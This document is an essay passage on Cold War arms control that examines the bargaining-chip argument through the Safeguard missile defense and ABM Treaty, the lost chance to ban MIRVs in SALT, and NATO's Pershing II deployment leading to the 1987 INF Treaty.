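Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to ban missile defenses altogether. The United States had offered a ban in August 1970, but the Soviets preferred to allow defenses only around the capitals. When Smith raised a ban again informally in July 1971, the Soviets were plainly interested, though they kept pressing for the capital-only plan in the formal sessions. The Joint Chiefs opposed a ban, and Nixon told Smith to drop it.

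The administration chose not to find out whether the Soviets would have agreed to a ban. Garthoff, who took part in these negotiations, concluded that pursuing bargaining chips can impede arms control.

### The treaty and the closing of Grand Forks

Under the treaty that Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, each country could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBMs, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Neither could build a nationwide defense or deploy ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. (Reagan's officials later reinterpreted these limits to make room for the Strategic Defense Initiative.) A joint commission would handle disputes over compliance.

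Congress refused to fund a site in Washington, and the Soviets had no interest in defending a missile field. In a 1974 protocol, the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The Soviets kept their site around Moscow, and the Americans kept theirs near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

Grand Forks operated only from October 1975 to February 1976. President Gerald Ford's administration wanted to keep it, but Congress shut it down. Burr calls this the first time Congress ended a nuclear weapons program on its own initiative. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush gave formal notice.

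### What Safeguard bought

Cooper notes that the Soviets signed the ABM Treaty less than five years after their refusal at Glassboro. He credits the American decisions to deploy missile defenses and MIRVs with helping to change Soviet leaders' minds. Gorbachev's rise, which skeptics use to explain the treaties of the 1980s, cannot explain the ABM Treaty because it was signed before he took power.

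Soviet statements give Cooper some support. In November 1969 Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, described a race in missile defenses as a threat to "equal security", whereas Kosygin had argued that defenses save lives. Semenov worried that even a thin system could grow into one that would help its owner strike first. In July 1971 he called the Minuteman sites the "nucleus of an area defense system". Because the Soviets were thinking about what Safeguard might become, it could have given the United States leverage even if it worked badly.

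But the Soviets also had reasons to doubt their own missile defenses. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviets had significantly scaled back their plans for Moscow's defenses, probably because they recognized that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. American war plans called for massive strikes on Soviet missile defenses at the start of a nuclear war, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). American missiles and warheads could have produced these doubts even without Safeguard.

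Woolf adds that Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had in Congress and may have discounted its value. Nitze thought they understood American politics well and adjusted their tactics accordingly. By January 1971, two of Kissinger's staff thought Congress was "highly unlikely" to fund a wider defense and might cancel Safeguard. They also reported an estimate that, compared with no defense, four sites would save only about ten more of the roughly one thousand Minuteman missiles.

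If Moscow expected Congress to cancel Safeguard, though, it could have waited. Instead it signed the ABM Treaty and accepted limits on its offensive missiles at the same time. Safeguard's leverage is easiest to see in those limits, because Nixon and Kissinger had wanted to trade it for them all along.

The Soviets had pressed for an ABM agreement first and a freeze on offensive forces later. In May 1971 they agreed to negotiate both at once. In April 1972 the Americans offered to compromise on ABM sites if the freeze also covered submarine missiles. The United States could hardly have made that offer without a missile defense program that worried the Soviets.

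Moscow gave up little, however. The freeze allowed it the 62 missile submarines it had originally wanted. Trachtenberg and colleagues report that its strategic nuclear arsenal grew from about 2,500 weapons in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, as it put more warheads on its missiles. They also cite Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defense official who worked on arms control. According to one American general's account of his comments, the ABM Treaty seemed to have left the Soviet Union with considerably more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had.

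Moscow probably signed partly to avoid a technological race that it expected to lose. But the treaty was also a good bargain for the Soviets, who could spend the savings on missiles. In his 2022 book *Competitive Arms Control*, Maurer argues that Nixon, Kissinger and Laird made a similar calculation, using the talks to steer the nuclear competition toward areas where the United States had the advantage. Because both governments had their own reasons to give up missile defenses, it is hard to say how much either one conceded.

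### Would research have been enough?

Some members of Congress argued in 1970 that funding research and development would give the negotiators enough leverage. Others replied that the United States would have nothing to trade for limits on Soviet defenses unless it committed to deploying its own. Smith had taken a position between the two that January. He wanted to limit Safeguard's second phase to research and development so that Washington could still agree to tight limits on deployment.

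The skeptics were probably right about the additional sites. Moscow had shown interest in the capital-only plan before the Senate voted on the sites in August 1970, and was still pushing for it a year later. The additional sites may have added some pressure for the offensive freeze, but they did little to change the Soviet position on missile defense.

The 1969 vote is harder to judge. If the amendment had passed, the Soviets would have had Galosh while the Americans were building nothing, and the Soviets might have been content to leave things that way. But they feared what a small American system might grow into, and a research program could have caused some of the same fear. A treaty would also have protected them against a later Congress reversing the decision.

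The negotiations over lasers and other future missile defenses are a small test of the bargaining-chip argument. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover these systems, although neither side had any to deploy. In November 1971 a Soviet negotiator, Aleksandr Shchukin, objected that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown. By early February the Soviets had largely accepted the American position, in a joint statement attached to the treaty. Kissinger did not expect such systems to matter before the 1980s, so neither side gave up much. But the United States got this limit without a weapon to trade, and Nixon had told his delegation not to discuss future systems in detail, to avoid drawing attention to American interest in them.

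## Multiple-warhead missiles and the rival who matches

During the same talks, the United States kept MIRVs, a weapon it might have traded. It had first tested them in August 1968, five years before the Soviet Union did. If a rival responds to a threatening new weapon by making concessions, Moscow should have offered something to stop MIRVs. Instead it built its own. The United States had meant MIRVs to keep it ahead, but the Soviet ones ended up threatening American missiles.

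### Why multiple warheads favor a first strike

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets in case one fails. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 can hit only 50 silos. The attacker then has no missiles left and the victim has 50, so striking first is a bad idea.

Now suppose that each missile carries ten warheads. The attacker can aim two warheads at each of the victim's 100 silos using only 20 of its 100 missiles, which leaves it 80 missiles with 800 warheads. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, both will fail against a given silo 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The victim can expect to keep about four missiles, with 40 warheads.

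The two forces were identical before the attack, so equal numbers don't remove the danger. Kissinger made this point in a 1983 Time essay, writing that multiple warheads restored the advantage of surprise. A missile with many warheads is more useful in a first strike and is also a more tempting target.

The calculation leaves out bombers and submarines at sea, which could still retaliate. In the late 1970s, American hawks warned that two Soviet warheads could destroy a Minuteman missile carrying three. One critic told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that two warheads had long been able to destroy perhaps 600 submarine warheads in a single American port, and that this had never been an irresistible temptation to attack. MIRVs made it more dangerous to rely on silos in a crisis, but they didn't make a first strike safe.

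### What the Americans wanted MIRVs for

Johnson authorized the MIRV program in January 1965. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, describes two early justifications. MIRVs would help American missiles get through Soviet missile defenses, and they were a cheap way to add firepower. The United States had stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, but it could double or triple the number of warheads without building new silos.

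Laird later added that MIRVs would leave more warheads intact after a Soviet attack, and that they were the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up while many in Congress were hostile to defense spending. In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes Laird's defense but also stresses that the United States wanted to be able to destroy Soviet forces. He mentions leverage in later negotiations as a "half-hearted" reason and considers it a poor excuse.

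MIRVs were therefore at most a marginal bargaining chip, but the United States could have traded them. In November 1969 Gerard Smith told Kissinger that suspending MIRV tests was the only thing Moscow might accept as a fair exchange for halting its missile build-up.

### How the chance for a ban was lost

By June 1969 the United States had flown seven Minuteman missiles with MIRVs and planned 21 more flights over the following year. That April, Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, had urged Nixon to propose a moratorium on testing. Kissinger advised Nixon that a moratorium would limit his options.

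Smith proposed a broader freeze, which he called "Stop Where We Are". It would have halted the Soviet missile build-up and banned MIRVs and missile defenses. Laurence Lynn, the Kissinger aide who had doubts about Safeguard, saw its appeal. If 400 SS-9s, the largest Soviet ICBMs of the time, carried eight warheads each, they could send 3,200 at the Minuteman silos, and Safeguard would have only a few hundred interceptors to stop them. The Joint Chiefs replied that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary without the protections of a treaty.

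Nixon did not allow Smith to offer the freeze. In October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". At the first SALT session in Helsinki, the American delegation was under orders not to raise the subject, and the Soviets didn't raise it either.

Pressure for a ban grew before the talks resumed in Vienna in April 1970. At the State Department, Spiers (1970) advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that a MIRV ban and very low limits on missile defense would serve American security best. The Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling for both countries to stop deploying offensive and defensive strategic weapons.

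Both governments then proposed a ban on MIRVs, but on terms that the other was almost certain to refuse.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side proposed terms that left it free to do what it most needed to do next. The Americans had already tested MIRVs successfully, and their plan would have let them keep manufacturing them. A member of the American delegation told WGBH that the United States could have legally built up "thousands and thousands of MIRVs", while the Soviets could not even have tested one. The Soviet plan would have let the Soviets catch up in testing, but the United States would have had to trust them not to produce or deploy the weapons, because satellites couldn't check either promise.

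The demand for inspections made the American offer even less acceptable. In Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Krepon quotes Dobrynin's complaint that the White House attached this condition because it knew Moscow would refuse. Krepon adds that the Americans wanted to inspect Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, restrict improvements to them and have early-warning radars dismantled. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration a "positive public posture" of having favored comprehensive limits.

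The delegation asked to add a production ban to the American proposal, and Washington refused. The delegate who spoke to WGBH said senior Soviet officials had told him they thought their government would accept a ban on testing, even though this would leave the United States ahead. These were only their opinions. William Hyland, who worked on Kissinger's staff, regretted the failure to ban MIRVs but doubted that Nixon could have imposed both a ban and tight ABM limits on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree. A realistic offer would have shown which view was right, and the United States would have lost little by making one.

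Some officials didn't want the offer to succeed. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, told Kissinger that the administration would find it easier to justify MIRVs in Congress if the Soviets kept the missile defense around Moscow that MIRVs were supposed to defeat.

### Why flight tests mattered most

A country can't rely on a new MIRV system without testing it in flight, and a rival can watch those flights with radar and satellites. After the tests, factories can make the warheads out of sight, and a missile carrying three may look the same in its silo as a missile carrying one. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the missile itself, and the Soviets considered such inspections too intrusive.

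The Joint Chiefs wanted inspections even for a ban on MIRV tests. But a presidential advisory committee led by John McCloy, a former senior official, concluded that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. In June 1970 McCloy warned Nixon that the American proposal almost guaranteed another round of the arms race.

A test ban would have worked best before either side had finished testing. The American lead made a ban easier for the United States to accept, since the Soviets would have had to start their tests from scratch and the United States could have seen them doing so. But the lead also made a ban harder for the Soviets to accept, and more so with every successful American flight. By the summer of 1970, the United States had completed its tests and begun to deploy the missiles. Hayes thought the opportunity for a ban disappeared because the program continued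 while the diplomats talked, and the Soviets would not accept a ban once only the Americans had tested the weapon.

### The Soviets catch up

SALT I limited missile launchers but not MIRVs. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads while the five-year agreement lasted, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was also confident about confining the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

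The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, about four years after the Americans. According to Kieninger, they then added about 500 warheads a year to their ICBM force. The numbers show how much MIRVs changed on each side:

- **United States:** Before MIRVs, its 1,710 long-range missiles could strike at most 1,710 separate targets. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, calculated that the same number of missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads under SALT I.
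- **Soviet Union:** Haig put its total at 3,700 warheads. Kieninger cites later intelligence projections of as many as 14,000 on Soviet ICBMs alone by the mid-1980s.

Krepon writes that MIRVs helped push both arsenals past 10,000 warheads. These totals don't all measure the same thing, but the American lead of 1972 clearly didn't last.

The United States tried to trade its lead in MIRVs when it was about to lose it. In spring 1973, Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* gave Nixon three options, and Nixon chose a freeze on land-based MIRVs. The United States would stop at 350 Minuteman missiles with MIRVs instead of the planned 550, and the Soviet Union would have none on its ICBMs. In return, the Soviets could keep their larger number of missiles. Both sides could continue putting MIRVs on submarines.

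This was a real concession, since it meant giving up MIRVs on 200 missiles. But the United States would have kept its 350 while the Soviets gave up a program that was nearly ready. Brezhnev flatly rejected the idea in May. That August Kissinger privately called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". A proposal in March 1974 would have let the Soviets have more missiles overall and the Americans more missiles with MIRVs. It failed because Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits.

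A lead in a technology that the rival can copy loses its bargaining value. Before deployment, both sides can agree to have none. Afterward, the leader must either scrap weapons it has paid for or ask the rival to accept permanent inferiority. The rival can refuse, since its own program will soon make it equal without any concession. The leader may still have a military advantage until then, but it has less and less to offer in negotiations.

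In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed at Vladivostok that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. The American plans in Kissinger's memorandum came to 1,046: 550 Minuteman missiles and 496 submarine-launched Poseidons. The ceiling therefore allowed the United States to deploy more MIRVs than it had planned the year before, even if some of the extra room was for the future Trident submarine missile. The agreement did at least set a limit, and Brezhnev, as a concession, stopped asking for compensation for American nuclear forces based in Europe.

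Shortly afterward, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". Krepon doubts that more thought would have helped, because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 explaining that Soviet MIRVs would make American ICBMs vulnerable. In 1979 Kissinger told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. The two sides did not agree to ban MIRVs on land-based missiles until START II, in 1993, and that treaty never took effect.

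### When both sides insist on equality

Hayes used the loss of the MIRV ban to support a wider argument. He accepted that equal forces could be stable and that a bargaining chip could sometimes end a competition, but he thought that pursuing equality and bargaining chips together kept arsenals from shrinking.

Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side starts a program to build 200 more. It offers to cancel the program if the rival scraps 200 existing missiles. The rival would then have 800 missiles against 1,000, so it refuses and starts a matching program. If the talks succeed, both sides cancel their programs and stay at 1,000. If the talks fail, or the agreement leaves out the new missiles, both go to 1,200. The bargaining chips therefore risk larger arsenals without giving either side a reason to go below 1,000.

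SALT I did not limit MIRVs, and both sides deployed more of them. The Vladivostok accord also fits the argument, because the Soviets wanted equality in MIRVs, where the Americans had been ahead, and the two sides reached it by setting a high common ceiling.

Hayes suggested that the United States could relax its demand for equality. NATO had for years accepted smaller ground forces than its opponents had, and the Nixon administration had once spoken of "strategic sufficiency" rather than equality. But he conceded that few American politicians would risk being accused of making their country the second military power.

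But his conclusion was too strong. In the example, the two sides could still cancel their new programs and also cut 200 old missiles each. They could also be equal by having none of a class of missiles, as the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed in the INF Treaty. Equality and bargaining chips make it harder to reach reductions by trading one program for another, but governments that want reductions for other reasons can still agree on them.

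### Would the Soviets have built MIRVs anyway?

Trachtenberg and colleagues reject the idea that American weapons programs drove the arms race, and they found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. They quote Harold Brown, then secretary of defense, who told Congress in 1979, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told them that Moscow did not follow when the United States reduced its ICBMs to single warheads.

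The CIA detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program in June 1969, before the United States had deployed any MIRVs. In *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2021), the researcher Pavel Podvig argues that the Soviets built theirs for reasons that had nothing to do with attacking American silos. He finds no evidence that they ever considered such an attack. The Soviets may well have wanted the weapon for their own purposes.

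But a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues also cite, found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, while their own defense industry largely determined how many weapons they built. MIRVs were such an advance, so the American program may have affected when the Soviets built MIRVs, even if it had less influence on how many.

If the Soviets were going to build MIRVs regardless, a unilateral American halt would probably have failed. That is little evidence against a mutual test ban, which would have let the United States resume testing if it saw a Soviet test. It also doesn't support the bargaining-chip argument, because a rival determined to have a weapon will not give it up in return for the other side giving up one it has already deployed.

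American MIRVs may still have helped the United States in the talks on missile defense by adding to Soviet doubts that such defenses could work. The resulting treaty then removed much of the original case for MIRVs by limiting the defenses they were designed to overcome. The United States kept deploying them, by then mainly to offset the growing number of Soviet missiles.

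## Pershing II, NATO's dual-track decision and the INF Treaty

A decade after the United States deployed MIRVs and the Soviet Union built its own, the United States deployed new missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union again responded with more of its own. Four years later, however, the two governments agreed to destroy all of these missiles. This is the best case for the bargaining-chip argument, because NATO offered talks before it deployed anything, deployed the missiles when the talks failed, and eventually got a better treaty than it had first asked for.

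### The SS-20 and the fear of decoupling

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976. The missile was mobile, carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe from Soviet territory, though not the United States. NATO had no land-based missile in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

West European governments worried that Soviet SS-20s could make an American president back down in a war. If the Soviet army, which was stronger on the ground, invaded West Germany and NATO used short-range nuclear weapons to stop it, the Soviet Union could threaten West European cities with these missiles. The president would then have to give way or fire long-range missiles at the Soviet Union, which would invite an attack on American cities. If Moscow expected the president to give way, the American promise to defend Europe would no longer deter it. Strategists called this "decoupling" Europe's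 defense from America's. New American missiles in Europe would give the president another option.

The problem predated the SS-20. Woolf points out that Soviet ICBMs could already hit the United States, and that many of NATO's short-range weapons would have exploded on West German soil. Close allies disagreed about how much the new missile had changed. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009), a collection of declassified documents, includes a record of talks in which British diplomats said the West Germans had "overreacted". When an American official told the West Germans that only perceptions had changed, one of them replied that "reality was changed".

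Soviet leaders seem to have given little thought to how NATO would react. A Soviet missile tester later said that the SS-20 was a replacement for obsolete missiles and that designers could build it from one stage of an existing ICBM. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites Vitaly Kataev, a former official in the Communist Party's defense industry department, who said that the defense minister and a few party secretaries had made the decision without expert advice, while missile designers and factories pushed hard for it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brezhnev underestimated NATO's reaction and did not believe that the alliance would deploy missiles of its own.

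### The decision of 12 December 1979

NATO's foreign and defense ministers met in Brussels on 12 December 1979 and chose two "parallel and complementary" policies (NATO, 1979). The United States would deploy 572 single-warhead missiles in Europe, with 108 Pershing IIs and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (GLCMs). It would also offer the Soviet Union talks on equal limits for such missiles. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile that could reach its target in minutes. The cruise missiles would take hours but could fly farther. Deployment was due to begin in late 1983, which left almost four years for negotiations.

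NATO's dual-track decision is the leading example of a conditional build-up, but the ministers never promised to cancel the missiles in return for a deal. They said a commitment to deploy was necessary for both NATO's defense and serious negotiations. They would examine NATO's requirements "in the light of concrete results" if the talks succeeded. In September, NATO's arms control group had advised that the need for new missiles did not depend on arms control. The missiles were therefore partly a hedge, and Moscow had some reason to doubt that it could bargain them away completely.

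NATO also chose not to match the Soviet force, which planners expected to have 3,900 warheads by the mid-1980s. An equal force might have suggested that the two sides could fight a nuclear war in Europe without involving American long-range missiles, the idea that frightened the West Germans.

The offer of talks helped NATO agree on the missiles. American officials thought the West German government needed arms control as a "cover" for supporting deployment. British diplomats worried that negotiations would become an excuse for not deploying. Denmark proposed a six-month delay. The Dutch wanted NATO to begin production and decide about deployment after seeing how the talks went. David Aaron, the White House representative, replied that the administration could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that nobody had agreed to deploy. In the end, Belgium and the Netherlands put off their decisions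 on hosting the missiles.

The ministers also announced that the United States would withdraw 1,000 older nuclear warheads from Europe, without asking for anything in return. Hayes had recommended this sort of unilateral step a few years earlier. NATO gave up little, since the Pentagon had wanted to remove the warheads for years, and the withdrawal mainly helped make the new missiles acceptable to the European public.

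### The zero option and the walk in the woods

In October 1979, before NATO had approved the plan, Brezhnev offered to reduce the number of medium-range nuclear weapons in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. He did not say whether the Soviet Union would stop deploying the SS-20. NATO went ahead, and a Soviet spokesman, Leonid Zamyatin, told reporters that NATO had destroyed the basis for talks. "We are not prepared to hold talks on such a basis," he said, according to The Press (1979), a New Zealand newspaper. Moscow changed its mind within a year, and formal negotiations opened in November 1981.

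Both sides made several proposals over the following years.

| Date | Proposal | Soviet missiles that would remain | New American missiles that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | Brezhnev's offer | A reduced number in the western Soviet Union | None |
| November 1981 | Reagan's zero option | None | None |
| July 1982 | "Walk in the woods" | 75 SS-20 launchers in range of Europe and 90 in Asia | 75 GLCM launchers and no Pershing IIs |
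| December 1982 | Offer by Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor | 162 in range of Europe, to match British and French missiles | None |
| October 1986 | Terms discussed at Reykjavik | 100 warheads, all in Asia | 100 warheads, all in the United States |
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | None | None |

Under the zero option, the Soviet Union would scrap its SS-20s and two older types of missile, and the United States would cancel its deployment. Fischer explains in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* why many people thought Reagan was not serious. Reagan was asking Moscow to destroy missiles it had already deployed, and in return he would cancel missiles that were not due for two years and that many Europeans opposed. Moscow called the offer a "propaganda ploy".

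Some of the American officials whom Cooper interviewed also believed that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the demand for a worldwide ban, had wanted Moscow to refuse. Two others recalled that the ban was made worldwide partly because Japan had objected to a deal that would have let the Soviet Union move its SS-20s from Europe to Asia. A Dutch diplomat had raised the idea of zero at NATO in November 1979, before Reagan took office, and Social Democrats in the Netherlands and West Germany were thinking along the same lines. Reagan himself hated nuclear weapons, and Fischer thinks he meant the offer sincerely, though that does not rule out the possibility that Perle intended it as a trap.

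In July 1982 Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator on these missiles, walked in the mountains near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and the two worked out a compromise without authority from either government. The Soviet Union would cut its SS-20s facing Europe by well over half. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy 75 GLCM launchers. Since each launcher held four missiles, the United States would have 300 warheads in Europe against 225 on the SS-20s.

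Both governments turned this down. Reagan did not see why the United States should give up its fast missiles while the Soviet Union kept some of its own, and Pentagon officials objected to losing the Pershing II. Moscow still would not accept any new American missiles in Europe.

Soviet offers improved as the deadline approached. By the end of 1982, before any American missile had arrived, Andropov was prepared to cut the number of SS-20s facing Europe sharply, so the threat of deployment had some bargaining value. But every formal Soviet offer before 1983 would have left Moscow with a force of modern missiles and the United States with none, so the threat alone got NATO much less than it eventually received.

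### The deadline passes

Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities. In West Germany the dispute helped bring down Helmut Schmidt's government, whose main party had turned against the plan. The Soviet Union encouraged the opposition and refused to accept intrusive inspections. As long as it seemed that a host country might back out, Moscow could hope to stop the deployment without giving up its own missiles.

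No host country backed out before deployment began. The first cruise missiles reached Britain in mid-November 1983. On 22 November the West German parliament voted for deployment, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day. Andropov then announced that the Soviet Union would resume deploying SS-20s facing Europe, station shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and move missile submarines closer to the American coast. NATO's planners had predicted in 1979 that 572 missiles would give Moscow "the necessary incentive" to negotiate seriously. Burr says this assessment proved incorrect. It certainly looked incorrect at the end of 1983, since the Soviet Union had responded with deployment plans of its own and left the talks.

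The deployment also came at a dangerous time. In *Elusive Equality*, a dissertation on the treaty's history, Vigil (2014) describes how Soviet intelligence had agents around the world looking for signs of a surprise American attack. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly concluded that it was malfunctioning. The Pershing II would have left less time for such a decision, the kind of danger Schelling saw in first-strike weapons.

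### From new talks to a treaty

In January 1985 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the American secretary of state, George Shultz, agreed to start new negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons and weapons in space. The talks opened in March, just as Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader. All 108 Pershing IIs were in place by the end of the year. The cruise missiles arrived more slowly, and the Netherlands never received any.

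The talks made little progress until January 1986, when Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, beginning with intermediate-range missiles in Europe and half of all long-range weapons. By the Reykjavik summit that October, he was no longer asking for compensation for British and French missiles. But he still insisted on a single package that included limits on SDI, which Reagan refused.

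On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would "untie the package" and accept a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. When Shultz visited Moscow in April, Gorbachev agreed to give up shorter-range missiles too. These included the SS-23, or Oka, although the Soviets said its range was only 400 kilometers, below the treaty's eventual lower limit of 500. Shultz had argued that if the Soviet Union kept such missiles, the United States must have the right to deploy the same number. The United States had no comparable missiles in Europe at the time, so Shultz was trading away a program that did not exist. In return, the Soviet Union gave up 239 modern missiles that it had only recently put into service.

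The concession infuriated the Soviet military. Gorbachev had kept Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of the room until after the discussion. Sergei Sokolov, the defense minister, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev dismissed him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew through Soviet air defenses and landed in central Moscow. The concession was more reasonable than its critics admitted, because Soviet officials privately knew that a version of the Oka could fly up to 600 kilometers.

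Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The National Security Archive (2019) gives the totals for each class.

| Range | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 GLCMs) |
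| Shorter (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 (718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s) | 169 older Pershing IAs |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Woolf gives a lower Soviet total of about 1,750, but on either count the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. *Milestones*, a State Department history, describes the treaty as the first to require destroying existing weapons instead of only limiting future deployments.

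A complete ban made verification easier. After the elimination period, any SS-20 would be a violation, so inspectors did not need to know how many there were. They could visit missile bases, storage sites and repair facilities, and each side could permanently monitor the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans monitored the plant at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20 and still made an ICBM that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union had rejected such intrusive verification for years, but in 1987 it surprised Washington by accepting the American demand for inspections "any time and place", and offered to go further than the United States wanted.

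The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty by developing a banned missile. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) recount in *The INF Treaty of 1987*.

### Why Moscow agreed

The American officials Cooper interviewed had little doubt that the deployments mattered. Ronald Lehman, who had worked at the National Security Council, said that the Soviets became serious in 1985 once they realized they had failed to block the Pershing II and divide NATO. Elaine Bunn, who had worked on the negotiations, called the deployments "absolutely essential". Cooper also stresses that Moscow agreed to resume talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so his reforms cannot explain that decision.

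These officials could see how Soviet negotiators behaved, but they had no access to the discussions in Moscow, and some of them had spent years working for the policy they were praising. The January agreement is also fairly weak evidence. It shows that Moscow was willing to resume talks, but not that it was willing to destroy every SS-20. One subject of the talks was space weapons, which Moscow had wanted to discuss since Reagan announced SDI.

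Woolf thinks the missiles alone were unlikely to have produced a treaty, because before Gorbachev the Soviet Union responded to their deployment by leaving the talks. She puts at least as much weight on Gorbachev's plans to reform the Soviet Union, which gave him a reason to limit the burden of the arms race whatever NATO did. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington in the early 1980s, wrote in his memoirs that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" because it made Soviet leaders dig in for a long confrontation.

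Woolf's argument is a good reply to the claim that deployment was enough, but it gives less reason to think deployment was unnecessary. A leader who wanted agreements might still have asked for much more in return if NATO had never built anything.

Soviet records indicate that Soviet leaders feared the Pershing II more than any other weapon in the negotiation. They thought it could reach Moscow and kill them before anyone could respond. Gassert and colleagues note that Soviet officials put its flight time at 5 to 8 minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Part of the difference came from weak Soviet early warning, which would have needed about ten minutes to confirm a launch. American specialists tried to explain that the missile was less accurate and had a shorter range than Moscow believed. Soviet officials never accepted this, and their belief mattered more in the bargaining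 than the missile's actual performance.

While preparing for a summit, Gorbachev privately described the Pershing IIs as "a gun pressed to our temple". In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he said that Soviet leaders had come to see their own deployment as a mistake because it had allowed the United States to install the Pershing II, and that this was why he had proposed at Reykjavik that both sides eliminate the missiles. The earlier remark suggests that he did not invent the fear afterward, though as a politician looking back he had reasons to emphasize how much danger he had removed.

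The Soviet military also wanted the Pershing II removed. Akhromeyev and a small group of General Staff officers wrote the 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, and Savranskaya and Blanton think one of its aims was to remove the Pershing II while preserving Soviet superiority in conventional forces. The officers expected Washington to refuse, much as Perle's critics thought he had expected Moscow to refuse the zero option. Gorbachev took the plan seriously and used it to hold his own generals to deep cuts. The military later supported the INF Treaty because it would remove the Pershing II, though many officers opposed including the Soviet Oka missile.

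The records of the decision to separate the treaty from the wider arms package support a different explanation. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum in favor of a separate treaty. His argument was mainly about American politics. Reagan had less than two years left in office, a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened him, and the right wing of his party was strong. If Gorbachev wanted a larger treaty on long-range weapons before Reagan left, he needed to make progress quickly. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, and a dramatic offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

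The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed the next day. According to notes published by the National Security Archive, Yegor Ligachev, one of the Politburo's more conservative members, said that cutting medium-range missiles would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defense. Neither he nor Yakovlev seems to have based his argument on the danger from the Pershing II. By then Soviet scientists had also persuaded Gorbachev that SDI was unlikely to work, which made it easier to separate the missile treaty from the dispute over SDI.

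The deployments therefore explain why Moscow wanted the American missiles removed better than they explain why it conceded so much. An equal trade of SS-20s for Pershing IIs and cruise missiles would have satisfied the Soviet military. Gorbachev also gave up the Oka and the missiles in Asia, and opened Soviet factories to inspectors, because he hoped the treaty would lead to much deeper cuts and an end to the Cold War.

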